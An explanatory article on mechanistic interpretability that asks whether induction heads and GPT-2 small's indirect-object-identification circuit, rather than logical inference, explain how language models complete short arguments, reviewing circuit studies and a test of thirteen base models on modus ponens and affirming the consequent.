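# Can induction and name-mover circuits explain apparent logical inference in language models?

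## Validity, attention heads and induction heads

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict how a text continues. They often complete short arguments with the conclusion that follows logically, but researchers disagree on what this shows about their ability to reason. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, discuss the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". A model that continues with "Sam made dinner." has given the right answer, but there are two quite different explanations of how it did so.

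On the inference account, the model's computation responds to the logical form of the premises. One premise makes Sam's cooking depend on Ann's lunch, the other confirms the lunch, and the model combines them to reach the conclusion. On the copying account, a mechanism that tracks names outputs "Sam" because Ann's name has occurred twice and Sam's only once. Another mechanism then repeats whatever followed "Sam" the first time, and neither mechanism uses the words "if" and "then".

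Both copying mechanisms exist in real models. The name tracker is the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, and the repeating mechanism is the induction head. Chan and colleagues point out that a hypothetical model with only these two mechanisms would still complete the Ann and Sam argument correctly.

### Validity and a working criterion

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whatever the words are about. The premises may be false or even meaningless. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives an example with invented words. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred must be splonky, and we can see this without knowing what a squirgle is. The Ann and Sam argument has the form called modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q).

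A working criterion for logical computation is that the model's output should change when a different connective, a negation or a reversed conditional changes what follows from the premises, and stay the same when only the topic, the names or the order of the premises change.

The Ann and Sam example illustrates the first half. If the second premise becomes "Ann did not have lunch", nothing follows about dinner. If the conditional is reversed ("If Sam made dinner, then Ann had lunch"), Ann having lunch no longer proves that Sam made dinner, since she might have had lunch anyway. If the first premise becomes "Ann had lunch or Sam made dinner", Sam may or may not have made dinner, because an ordinary "or" allows one or both to be true. Ann still occurs twice and Sam once in all of these prompts, so the copying account predicts "Sam made dinner" every time. Not every change of connective tests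 that account. "Ann had lunch and Sam made dinner" still entails that Sam made dinner, so a model that gives the same answer there is correct.

The second half of the criterion does less to separate the two accounts. Swapping the meals for tax returns, renaming the characters or moving "Ann had lunch" to the front changes neither the valid conclusion nor the name counts, so a model that only copies names would still pass. These changes guard against a different shortcut, in which the model neither infers nor copies but relies on associations it has learned about the subject matter, such as lunches and dinners tending to appear together.

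Passing such tests is only behavioural evidence, since a model could have memorised responses to a few common forms. Shanahan sets a stricter standard. He argues that people can trust a theorem prover because the causal structure of its computation mirrors the truth-preserving structure of the problem. To trust a bare language model in the same way, someone would have to reverse-engineer it and find a mechanism of that kind. Most of the evidence on copying and inference comes from attempts to reverse-engineer models.

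### Next-token prediction and the parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which is higher for tokens more likely to come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model then outputs a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of the softmax, the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for "Sam" is 2 points higher than the logit for "Ann", "Sam" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. Researchers therefore often summarise a model's preference between two candidates by the logit difference, which is one candidate's logit minus the other's.

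A base model has had only this training in prediction, with no later training to follow instructions. Shanahan stresses that when such a model is given the prompt "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore", it is being asked which words are likely to follow, not instructed to deduce anything. "Socrates is mortal" happens to be both the likely continuation and the valid one. Chan and colleagues go further and call valid conclusions from base models coincidental by-products of linguistic plausibility. The training objective alone does not establish this stronger claim. If people who write "therefore" usually continue with something that follows logically, a mechanism sensitive to logical form would predict their texts better than copying would, and training could in principle produce one. Determining whether it did so in a given model requires examining that model's internals.

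Nearly all the models at issue are transformers, which keep a vector called the residual stream at each token position. The vector begins as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token, and every later component reads from it and adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers unless some component deletes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head works with perhaps 64 or 128, which lets many components use the stream without interfering. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits.

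Each layer contains attention heads and, in most models, a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP works on one position at a time. Only the heads move information between positions, so anything the premises contribute to the word after "Therefore," must have passed through a head.

A head has two jobs: deciding where to look and deciding what to copy from there. For the first, it computes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from each position available to it, and it attends most strongly where query and key match. For the second, it takes the residual stream at the attended positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the current position. In symbols, the head's output at position *i* is

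Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*, Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*, and W_O W_V is the product of two learned matrices that determines what moves across. The matrices that set A are separate ones. Elhage and colleagues showed that researchers can analyse the two jobs independently, and their smallest models display the cost of the split. A single head that raises both "in mind" and "at bay" after an earlier "keep" must also raise "in bay" and "at mind", because where it looks and what it promotes cannot coordinate any further.

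The same study found that copying is the most common thing such heads do. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be copying heads, meaning that when one attended to a token, it made that token more likely to come next.

### The induction head, step by step

A plain copying head can repeat a word that seems plausible at the current point, but it can't look up what followed the current token earlier in the text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. For example, if "Harry Potter" has occurred in a text and the latest token is "Harry", the head promotes "Potter" (assuming, for simplicity, that each name is one token).

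1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At "Potter" it reads "Harry" and adds that information to the residual stream. The position now holds two facts: the token here is "Potter", and the one before it was "Harry".
2. In a later layer, the induction head works at the second "Harry". Its query amounts to a search for a position whose preceding token was "Harry". The key at "Potter" contains exactly that, so the head attends there.
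3. The head copies the identity of the attended token, "Potter", into the stream at the second "Harry" and so raises the logit of "Potter" as the next token.

This division of labour is why the mechanism needs two layers. A head computes the attention between two positions using only the vectors at those positions. In the first layer, the vector at "Potter" contains no information about its neighbour, and heads in the same layer work in parallel, so none of them can use another's output. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this reasoning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by changing the architecture to let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, so step 1 no longer needed an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier context, which ordinary one-layer models never did.

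In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) silenced the two previous-token heads in a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters. The share of attention that one induction head gave to the right position on a repeated sequence fell from 70% to 1%.

Some models reach the same result through a slightly different mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a variant in which an early head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position.

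The rule that "A B … A" should continue with "B" applies to any A and B, whatever they mean, which makes induction a serious alternative to inference as an explanation. After "Sam" in the Ann and Sam prompt, induction supplies "made", "dinner" and the full stop in turn, but it does not supply "Sam" itself. The prompt ends in a comma, and the only earlier comma came before "then", so the strict rule would promote "then". The copying account therefore needs name tracking for the first word of the conclusion and induction for the rest.

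The work on induction heads and the IOI circuit dates from the first years of research into the internal mechanisms of language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), places it among the studies that carried circuit analysis from image networks to language. Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues then examined 34 transformers of up to 13 billion parameters and found that every one with more than one layer formed induction heads. The heads appeared abruptly, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text. The evidence that the heads caused this improvement was strong for small models without MLPs but only correlational for the largest. Still, induction heads turned up so reliably that a copying explanation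 is worth considering for almost any transformer.

### Scores on repeated random tokens

Researchers can't read a large model's circuits directly from its weights, so they identify induction heads by their behavior. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Prefix matching means that the head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current one. Copying means that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, only the repetition, and not grammar or meaning, can help predict the next token.

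To measure prefix matching, the team generated 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated the sequence four times and averaged the head's attention to the positions induction would pick. The copying score uses 25 random tokens without repeats. It measures how much of the head's direct increase in the logits goes to the attended token, as a share expressed on a scale from −1 to 1. Both scores are averages over ten sequences. Fittschen and colleagues used a similar probe, with 128 random tokens repeated once. They counted a head as an induction head if it scored above 0.3, where chance would give about 0.008.

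High scores for copying or prefix matching do not establish what a head does on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues list a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that scores 0.89 for copying and 0.75 for prefix matching, and it repeats passages word for word. Another head scores higher on prefix matching (0.85) but only 0.20 on copying, and it helps with translation in multilingual text.

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains how this can happen. Some heads may do complicated work that depends on the richness of natural text, but on random tokens they do the only useful thing left. In GPT-2 small, for example, two of the name-mover heads at the end of the IOI circuit, which output a name from the context, rank in the top 10% of the model's heads on both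 scores. So do two heads that the circuit's discoverers called induction heads, although in the circuit these influence later heads rather than promoting a token directly. The researcher also reports that some heads in GPT-2 small depend heavily on distant context but score low, so the test misses them.

Even if high-scoring heads are active when a model processes a logical argument, they may not be copying there. A head with a low score may also be copying in some way that random tokens do not elicit.

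### How much the simple mechanism explains

The three-step account is incomplete even in models whose circuits researchers can study. Redwood Research tested it in two-layer models without MLPs. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood describes replacing heads' attention with idealised patterns and measuring how much of each head's contribution to prediction remained. For the previous-token head, attention to only the preceding token preserved 99%. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token of the text, which such heads attend to when there is no match, preserved about 65%. Allowing for matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%.

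Redwood later tested the wiring itself more harshly with a method called causal scrubbing, which replaces every input that a hypothesis says a component doesn't use with one from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model's predictions should not get worse. The researchers chose passages ending in tokens for which induction is especially helpful. When they fed the two induction heads entirely from unrelated text, the model's loss (its average penalty for poor predictions) rose from 0.160 to 0.213. Scrubbing under a good hypothesis should avoid this increase of 0.053.

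They then restricted the head's three inputs to the information in the simple account: the current token for the query, the previous-token head's output for the key, and the attended token for the copy. This recovered 35% of the gap. Restricting one input at a time recovered 90% for what the head copies, 79% for the key and 51% for the query. The account was therefore weakest at explaining where the head attends. When they let the head use the last three tokens instead of one, and included other first-layer heads that add to the token's representation, recovery rose to 86%.

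The essay on induction heads leaves open whether the simple story is mostly true with details missing or describes only a small part of what the heads do. For the question of logical inference, the kind of detail missing matters more than the amount. Matching on three tokens instead of one, for example, is a more selective form of repetition and brings the head no closer to logic. But if the description is this incomplete for a two-layer model, the label "induction head" is weak evidence of what a head does in the middle of a model with billions of parameters.

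### Patching, ablation, necessity and sufficiency

Attention patterns and scores are observations. To find out which components cause an output, researchers intervene on the model while it runs. The two basic interventions are activation patching and ablation.

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ as little as possible. Chan and colleagues explain it with a syllogism in letters. The "clean" prompt is "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", which should continue with "C". The "corrupt" prompt replaces the second B with Q, which breaks the chain from A to C. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores every head's output, then runs it on the corrupt prompt and replaces one head's output with the stored one. If the answer moves back towards "C", that head carries information that matters to the answer.

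In an invented example, "C" scores 15.0 and "B" scores 11.0 on the clean prompt, a logit difference of 4.0. On the corrupt prompt the scores are 12.5 and 12.0, a difference of 0.5. When the researcher patches one head into the corrupt run, the scores become 13.8 and 11.2, a difference of 2.6. The patch restored 2.1 of the 3.5 points lost to the corruption, or 60%. If patching another head gives a difference of 0.6, that head restored about 3% and probably has little to do with the task.

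Replacing B with Q breaks the logical chain, but it also removes the repetition of B. Patching locates the information that distinguishes two prompts, so this experiment would identify a head that merely registers repeated letters as readily as one that links premises.

Ablation removes a component's contribution and leaves the rest of the model running. The researcher may set the component's output to zero, or replace it with an average or with its output on some other text. The choice affects the result, because later heads may use that output either as content to pass on or as a guide to where to attend. Olsson and colleagues usually kept all attention patterns as they were before the ablation, so that only the content was removed. In small models without MLPs, ablating induction heads this way removed almost all of the advantage that the models drew from earlier text. Ablating most of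 the other heads seemed to increase that advantage, probably because the damage made ordinary prediction worse and left more for the context to contribute. An increase in this measure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has improved.

Together, these interventions support claims about necessity and sufficiency. A set of components is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the researcher disables everything else. Neither property implies the other. For example, when two heads do the same job, each may be sufficient but not necessary, because removing one leaves the other in place.

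Fittschen and colleagues provide a case of the opposite kind, although they intervened on a model's weights and measured the effect on later training. They trained a model on English, gave it a fresh vocabulary so that nothing tied to particular words could carry over, and found that it still learned new English text faster than an untrained model. Transplanting the induction circuit, which consisted of the whole first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads, into an untrained model transferred 79% of this head start. When they reset the same parts to random values in the original model and kept the rest, only 6% remained, so the circuit was necessary and largely sufficient. Resetting the first layer alone removed 70% of the head start, but transplanting it alone transferred just 14%, because the later heads depend on its output and it achieves little without them. They also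 built a version of the circuit by hand, using statistics measured on random tokens and none of the original weights, and it matched the whole head start.

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models (2024)* tests whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for solving syllogisms whose terms are letters. Removing the circuit's components steadily degraded the model's performance, and the circuit alone fully restored it. The circuit includes induction heads that collect information about the repeated middle term, heads that suppress that term, and heads that carry a token to the last position. A circuit can therefore be necessary and sufficient for reaching a valid conclusion while consisting largely of the components that the copying account describes.

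## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The name tracker in the copying account comes from a study of one sentence pattern in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how the model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". The expected word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

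The team built its prompts from 15 templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Each template came in two orders, with either the giver or the recipient named first. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the recipient above the giver 99.3% of the time. The recipient's logit exceeded the giver's by an average of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The recipient's name had an average probability of 49%, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names.

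To find the heads responsible, the researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to particular later components and leaves its other effects alone. The replacement activations came from prompts that used the same templates with three different names, so no name occurred twice. The researchers found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

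### From the second "John" to "Mary"

The circuit processes the John and Mary sentence in four steps. Researchers label heads by layer and by number within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.9 is a head in the tenth layer.

1. Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record the position of that earlier occurrence.
2. Induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) work at the same position and supply the same information by a longer route. With the help of two previous-token heads, they attend to "and", the word after the first "John". Later heads use the output as a sign that "John" is a repeat and as a pointer to its first occurrence.
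3. S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, where "S" stands for the subject, John) work at the last word, "to". They attend to the second "John", collect the information stored there, and alter the queries of later heads so that these attend less to "John".
4. Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also work at "to". They attend to earlier names and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Because the S-inhibition heads have steered them away from "John", that name is usually "Mary".

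On average, the name movers gave 0.59 of their attention to the recipient's name. The researchers also simulated each head attending only to a single name. That name was among the five most likely tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A name mover will therefore copy almost any name it attends to, and which name it attends to depends on earlier heads.

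The S-inhibition heads send two signals. A token signal identifies the name to avoid, and a position signal identifies the place to avoid, whatever name stands there. The researchers separated the two by taking these heads' outputs from altered sentences and patching them into the original run. With random names in the original positions, the logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name but the positions swapped, it fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Reversing both signals gave −3.16. A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried, with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference:

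logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

Here P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. T is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The position signal, which points to a place in the text, accounts for most of the effect.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports that the smallest set of heads sufficient for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small consists of three of the four S-inhibition heads. No pair of heads scored above 0.466, and the threshold for sufficiency was 0.9. S-inhibition heads do not output names themselves, so they determine which name later heads copy.

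### Negative and backup name movers

Two other heads at the end of the circuit, the negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10), make the correct answer less likely. They attend to names much as the name movers do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the model's predictions and so limits its loss when it is wrong.

The researchers found the backup name movers by accident. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they knocked out all three at once, expecting the model to fail. The logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The circuit includes eight of these backups. Before the knockout, four of them already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two favoured "John". The researchers guess that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training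 technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but did not test this.

With backups like these, a head that a researcher removes without harm may still have been producing the answer in the intact model.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways, each time replacing the outputs of the heads outside it with their averages on the three-name prompts.

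A circuit is faithful if it performs as well as the model. This circuit's mean logit difference was 87% of the model's, falling 0.46 short of 3.56.

A circuit is complete if it still matches the model after the same heads are removed from both. If the circuit lacks a backup that the model has, the removal will impair the circuit but not the model. The two stayed close when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. However, a search for the most damaging sets found some that left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not identify what the sets had in common.

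A circuit is minimal if every head in it matters. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal its contribution, and every head accounted for at least 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the completeness test, by the study's own account. It also covers only attention heads. The MLPs stayed active throughout, and knocking out every MLP after the first layer reduced the logit difference to −1.1.

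### Elimination or repetition

The task looks like reasoning by elimination: there are two people and John is the giver, so Mary must be the recipient. This argument is valid (P or Q; not P; therefore Q) if we assume that the bottle goes to one of the two and that nobody gives it to himself. The circuit produces the same answer by tracking which name is repeated, and none of its steps involves giving or receiving. The two methods always agree on the original prompts because the giver's name is always the repeated one.

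*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) shows that the task can be posed without a verb or an object. Its training data consist of sequences like "John Mary Mary" between two marker tokens, after which the model must output "John". As in full sentences, the correct answer is the name that appears only once.

Repeating both names separates the two methods. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives her the milk. Elimination still yields "Mary", but both names are now duplicated. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and GPT-2 small ranked the giver's name above the recipient's on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the logit difference rose slightly to 3.64, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the drop. This is good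 evidence that the model relies on repetition. But it still got about three quarters of the prompts right, which is hard to explain if it uses only repetition.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) examined this remaining success. On the paper's own prompts, the model's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12 with a second "Mary" and to 1.23 with a third. The circuit on its own should have done worse than the model, but it did better, with logit differences of 2.72 and 3.17.

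The researchers traced this surprising result to the ablation. In the published circuit, only the second "John" feeds the duplicate-token heads, and the ablation replaces their input from all other words with averages. The circuit therefore detects that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is, which reveals the answer. When the researchers restored the routes from the repeated "Mary", without adding any heads, the circuit's logit difference dropped to 1.62 and 0.97, somewhat below the model's.

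In the intact model, S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attended mostly to the second "John", while 8.6 divided its attention about equally between the two repeated names. A previous-token head also favoured whichever name came first in the prompt, and the model did better when the recipient's name came first. The preference for the second "John" might reflect his role as the subject of "gave" or his being the last person mentioned. He is mentioned last in all these prompts, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

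### Name order, passives and other variants

In 2026 two groups examined how much the circuit depends on the form of the prompt. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured GPT-2 small's accuracy on six variants. It scored 99.6% with the repeated name first, 98.8% with the other name first, 94.8% on passives and 99.8% when "Person X" and "Person Y" replaced the names. Accuracy fell to 68.4% when a filler sentence mentioned the recipient again, and to 60.8% when two of three people gave the drink together. The last result is hard to explain with a simple rule of choosing the unrepeated name, because the third person's name is still the only one that occurs once.

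The passives end in phrases like "John was given a drink by", with "Mary" as the correct answer. John now receives and Mary gives, but the answer is still the name that occurs once. Elimination also gives "Mary", so high accuracy on passives fits both accounts.

Rai and colleagues then used an automated method to find a separate circuit for each variant, keeping the highest-scoring 5% of connections, and tested each circuit on related variants. Their faithfulness score is 1 when a circuit matches the model's logit difference and 0 when it does no better than a model with every component ablated.

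- Circuits from active sentences worked on passives about as well as the passives' own circuit, or better (0.49 and 0.85 for the two name orders, against 0.52). The passive circuit did less well on active sentences.
- The circuit from prompts with the unrepeated name first scored only 0.52 on the opposite order, where that order's own circuit scored 0.85. In the other direction there was little loss (0.55 against 0.59).
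- Between names and letters, neither circuit transferred well. The name circuit scored 0.56 on letters, against 0.83 for the letters' own circuit, and the letter circuit scored 0.60 on names, against 0.73.

The first result fits a mechanism that is largely insensitive to who gives and who receives. The last result is harder to reconcile with a single name tracker that works on any symbol. The name and letter circuits shared 30% of their combined connections. For comparison, two circuits found from separate halves of the same prompts shared 58%, and two random circuits would share under 3%.

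Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt individually in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups, one for each name order, and other wording had no clear effect. Name mover 9.9 was active in both groups, but different information determined its behavior in each. In Pythia-160M, another small model, wording mattered more.

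When the repeated name comes first, as in the John and Mary sentence, four heads mark the other name with a feature labelled "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at "to", and head 9.9 attends to the name that matches. When the repeated name comes second, the answer is the first name, and 9.9 relies on more general cues to parallel or repeated structure. A language model proposed these labels and a separate judging step checked them, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. However, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported a similar "consecutive entity" feature that leads the name movers to the answer when the repeated name comes first.

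Wang and colleagues focused on the queries at "to" because they assumed that the recipient's name came too early in the sentence to carry much task-specific information. The later work suggests that the model finds "Mary" partly by its position in the phrase "John and Mary". Using that cue requires neither counting repeated names nor inferring who has the bottle.

### Testing the circuit on the model's errors

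All three original tests used average logit differences. Since GPT-2 small almost always gets the task right, a circuit can score well on these averages and still miss whatever causes the model's errors. In September 2026, Zhang, Geng and colleagues proposed in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* to test circuits separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. For each group, they measured how often the circuit and the model preferred the same one of the two names.

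GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 test prompts. The team scored the circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 prompts the model answered correctly. They tested the manual circuit of 26 heads and three circuits from automated methods, which chose connections to match the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes. Under mean ablation, the circuits matched the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

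| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness (mean ablation) | Errors reproduced (mean ablation) | Errors reproduced (resample ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 11.4% | 17.6% |

Faithfulness here is 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the model's own logit difference, so the manual circuit's 0.956 isn't directly comparable with the original 87%. With only two names to choose from, a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error must give the right answer. The manual circuit was therefore correct on about 85% of the prompts that the model got wrong.

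Resample ablation, which replaces activations with those from one other prompt rather than with an average, raised the manual circuit's score on errors to 40.6%. But the circuit's agreement on correct prompts fell to 91.2% and its faithfulness fell to 0.644, so the improvement came partly from making the circuit worse at the task.

Near-ties, which any small disturbance would tip the other way, do not explain why the manual circuit agrees with the model's correct answers far more often than with its errors. Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers that the model had given by an equally narrow margin, and the circuit still agreed with 94.9% of the correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors.

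A search over 3,574 possible additions to the manual circuit, each consisting of one head at one position, selected 63. On 26,000 held-out prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2% for the manual circuit. Agreement on the prompts the model got right fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions of a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Biasing the manual circuit towards the repeated name, with the same loss of correct answers, reproduced 20%. The 63 additions therefore contain information about which particular prompts the model gets wrong.

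The researchers then traced how the additions produced the 137 newly recovered errors, most of which involved the S-inhibition heads. In one example, Courtney gives a bone and the model predicts "Courtney" instead of "Sara" as the recipient. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object, which changes the S-inhibition heads' output and makes the name movers attend more to the repeated name. Patching only this altered output into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. Replacing the object information with that from a sentence about a snack restored the right answer on 107 prompts. Holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the swap eliminated 68 of those corrections.

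A smaller effect starts in the first layer, where five heads change how the model represents the correct name. The regular name movers then retrieve that name less, and the negative name movers retrieve it more. Changing only the keys at the correct name reproduced 35 of the errors.

A rule based only on repetition cannot account for the difference between a bone and a snack. Zhang and colleagues do not know which property of the object matters, and their tracing covers only one circuit and the errors it recovered. Still, the heads that track repetition also respond to the content of the sentence, which the standard tests had not shown.

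### Borrowing the circuit for logical arguments

The thought experiment about Ann and Sam treats the IOI circuit as a self-contained device that outputs the unrepeated name. In GPT-2 small, the name movers are closer to a shared output stage. Finding them active after "Therefore," would explain how "Sam" reached the output but not why the model selected it. That selection depends on the queries and keys that guide the name movers, and Zhang and colleagues' results show that these can carry information from elsewhere in the sentence. A head that responded to "if" and "then" could, in principle, influence the answer by the same route.

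An argument may also lack some of the IOI task's cues. Ann and Sam appear in separate clauses, never as the pair "Ann and Sam", so the "second item" feature may have nothing to mark. An IOI prompt ends in "to", which calls for a recipient, whereas "Therefore," can introduce almost anything. An experiment would have to test whether the circuit operates on such a prompt at all.

Wang and colleagues computed their ablation averages separately for each template to hold the grammar constant and isolate the names. Any contribution that "gave" and "to" make in every sentence of a template therefore remained in place, even in heads outside the circuit. If someone studied modus ponens the same way, with one "if … then" template and different names, the averages would preserve whatever the model computes from the connective. The resulting circuit could consist entirely of name-tracking heads even if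 the model also used the logical form. Detecting that use would require prompts that vary the connective while keeping the pattern of names the same.

Errors are another way to test the copying account, which predicts particular wrong answers, such as "Sam made dinner" after a premise from which nothing follows. If a copying circuit explains a model's behavior, it should give these wrong answers on the same prompts as the model and on no others. Zhang and colleagues regard this match as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, since a circuit could make the same errors for the wrong reasons.

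## Modus ponens and affirming the consequent in thirteen base models

If copying explains why a model reaches valid conclusions, it should also lead the model to predictable invalid ones. To identify these, Chan and colleagues predicted, in a November 2025 preprint, how a hypothetical model with only an IOI circuit and an induction circuit would complete six short arguments. They then tested two of the six argument forms on 13 real base models.

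### Six arguments and one procedure

Each prompt has two premises followed by "Therefore,".

| Prompt | First premise | Second premise | Completion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| E2 | Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. | Ann did not have lunch. | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| E3 | Ann had lunch and Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner | Yes |
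| E4 | Ann had lunch if and only if Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch. | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| E5 | If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. | Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch | No |
| E6 | Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. | Sam made dinner. | Ann had lunch | No |

In E1, the IOI circuit outputs "Sam", the name that occurs only once, and the induction circuit copies the rest of Sam's clause, including the full stop. E2, E3 and E4 work the same way, because the second premise mentions Ann in each.

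The conclusions follow for four different reasons. E1 is modus ponens, and E2 is an argument by elimination. In E3 the conclusion follows from the first premise alone. In E4 each event implies the other. None of these differences affects the two circuits, nor does the "not" in E2.

In E5 and E6 the second premise mentions Sam, so "Ann" is the name that occurs once, and the model writes that Ann had lunch. In E5 this is the fallacy of affirming the consequent (if P then Q; Q; therefore P), since Sam may have made dinner for some other reason. The error in E6 is arguably worse. If "or" allows both events, nothing follows about whether Ann had lunch. If "either … or" means exactly one of the two, the premises imply that Ann did *not* have lunch, which is the opposite of what the model wrote.

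The two circuits don't explain how the model ends the sentence in E5 and E6, so some other part of the model would have to do that. In E1 to E4, a full stop follows the clause that the model copies. In E5 and E6, a comma follows "Ann had lunch", so strict induction would produce the comma and probably continue into the rest of the first premise.

### 7,600 prompts of each form

Chan and colleagues turned E1 and E5 into templates. They drew 20 pairs of first names at random from a list of common names and wrote 20 predicates by hand, such as "had lunch". The predicates form 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, which combine with the 20 pairs of names to give 7,600 prompts of the valid form. The researchers then replaced the second premise of each prompt with the other clause of the conditional to make 7,600 matching prompts of the invalid form.

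The 13 models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. All of them used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, so each model gave a single output per prompt. An output counted as a match only if it began with the exact sentence that the two-circuit model predicts, including the full stop. This rule excluded hedged answers like "we cannot say for certain whether Ann had lunch". It also excluded "Ann had lunch or he did not have lunch", which is odd but valid, because it is a tautology.

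Each model therefore has two scores, its match rate on valid-form prompts and its match rate on invalid-form prompts. A model that drew the valid conclusion and avoided the fallacy would score high on the first and low on the second. Most of the 13 models instead clustered towards the corner of the plot where both rates are highest. They usually wrote "Sam made dinner." after modus ponens, and just as often wrote "Ann had lunch." after affirming the consequent.

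The clearest exception was gemma-3-1b-pt, a pre-trained Gemma model with one billion parameters, which had a high rate on the valid form and a low rate on the invalid form. Chan and colleagues read the outliers' outputs and found that these models were not recognising the fallacy, although gemma-3-1b-pt's rates are consistent with that explanation. When the models missed the target, they tended to write something irrelevant or invalid that closely resembled it. Some outputs had the wrong tense ("Sam makes dinner") and others mixed the two predicates ("Ann had dinner").

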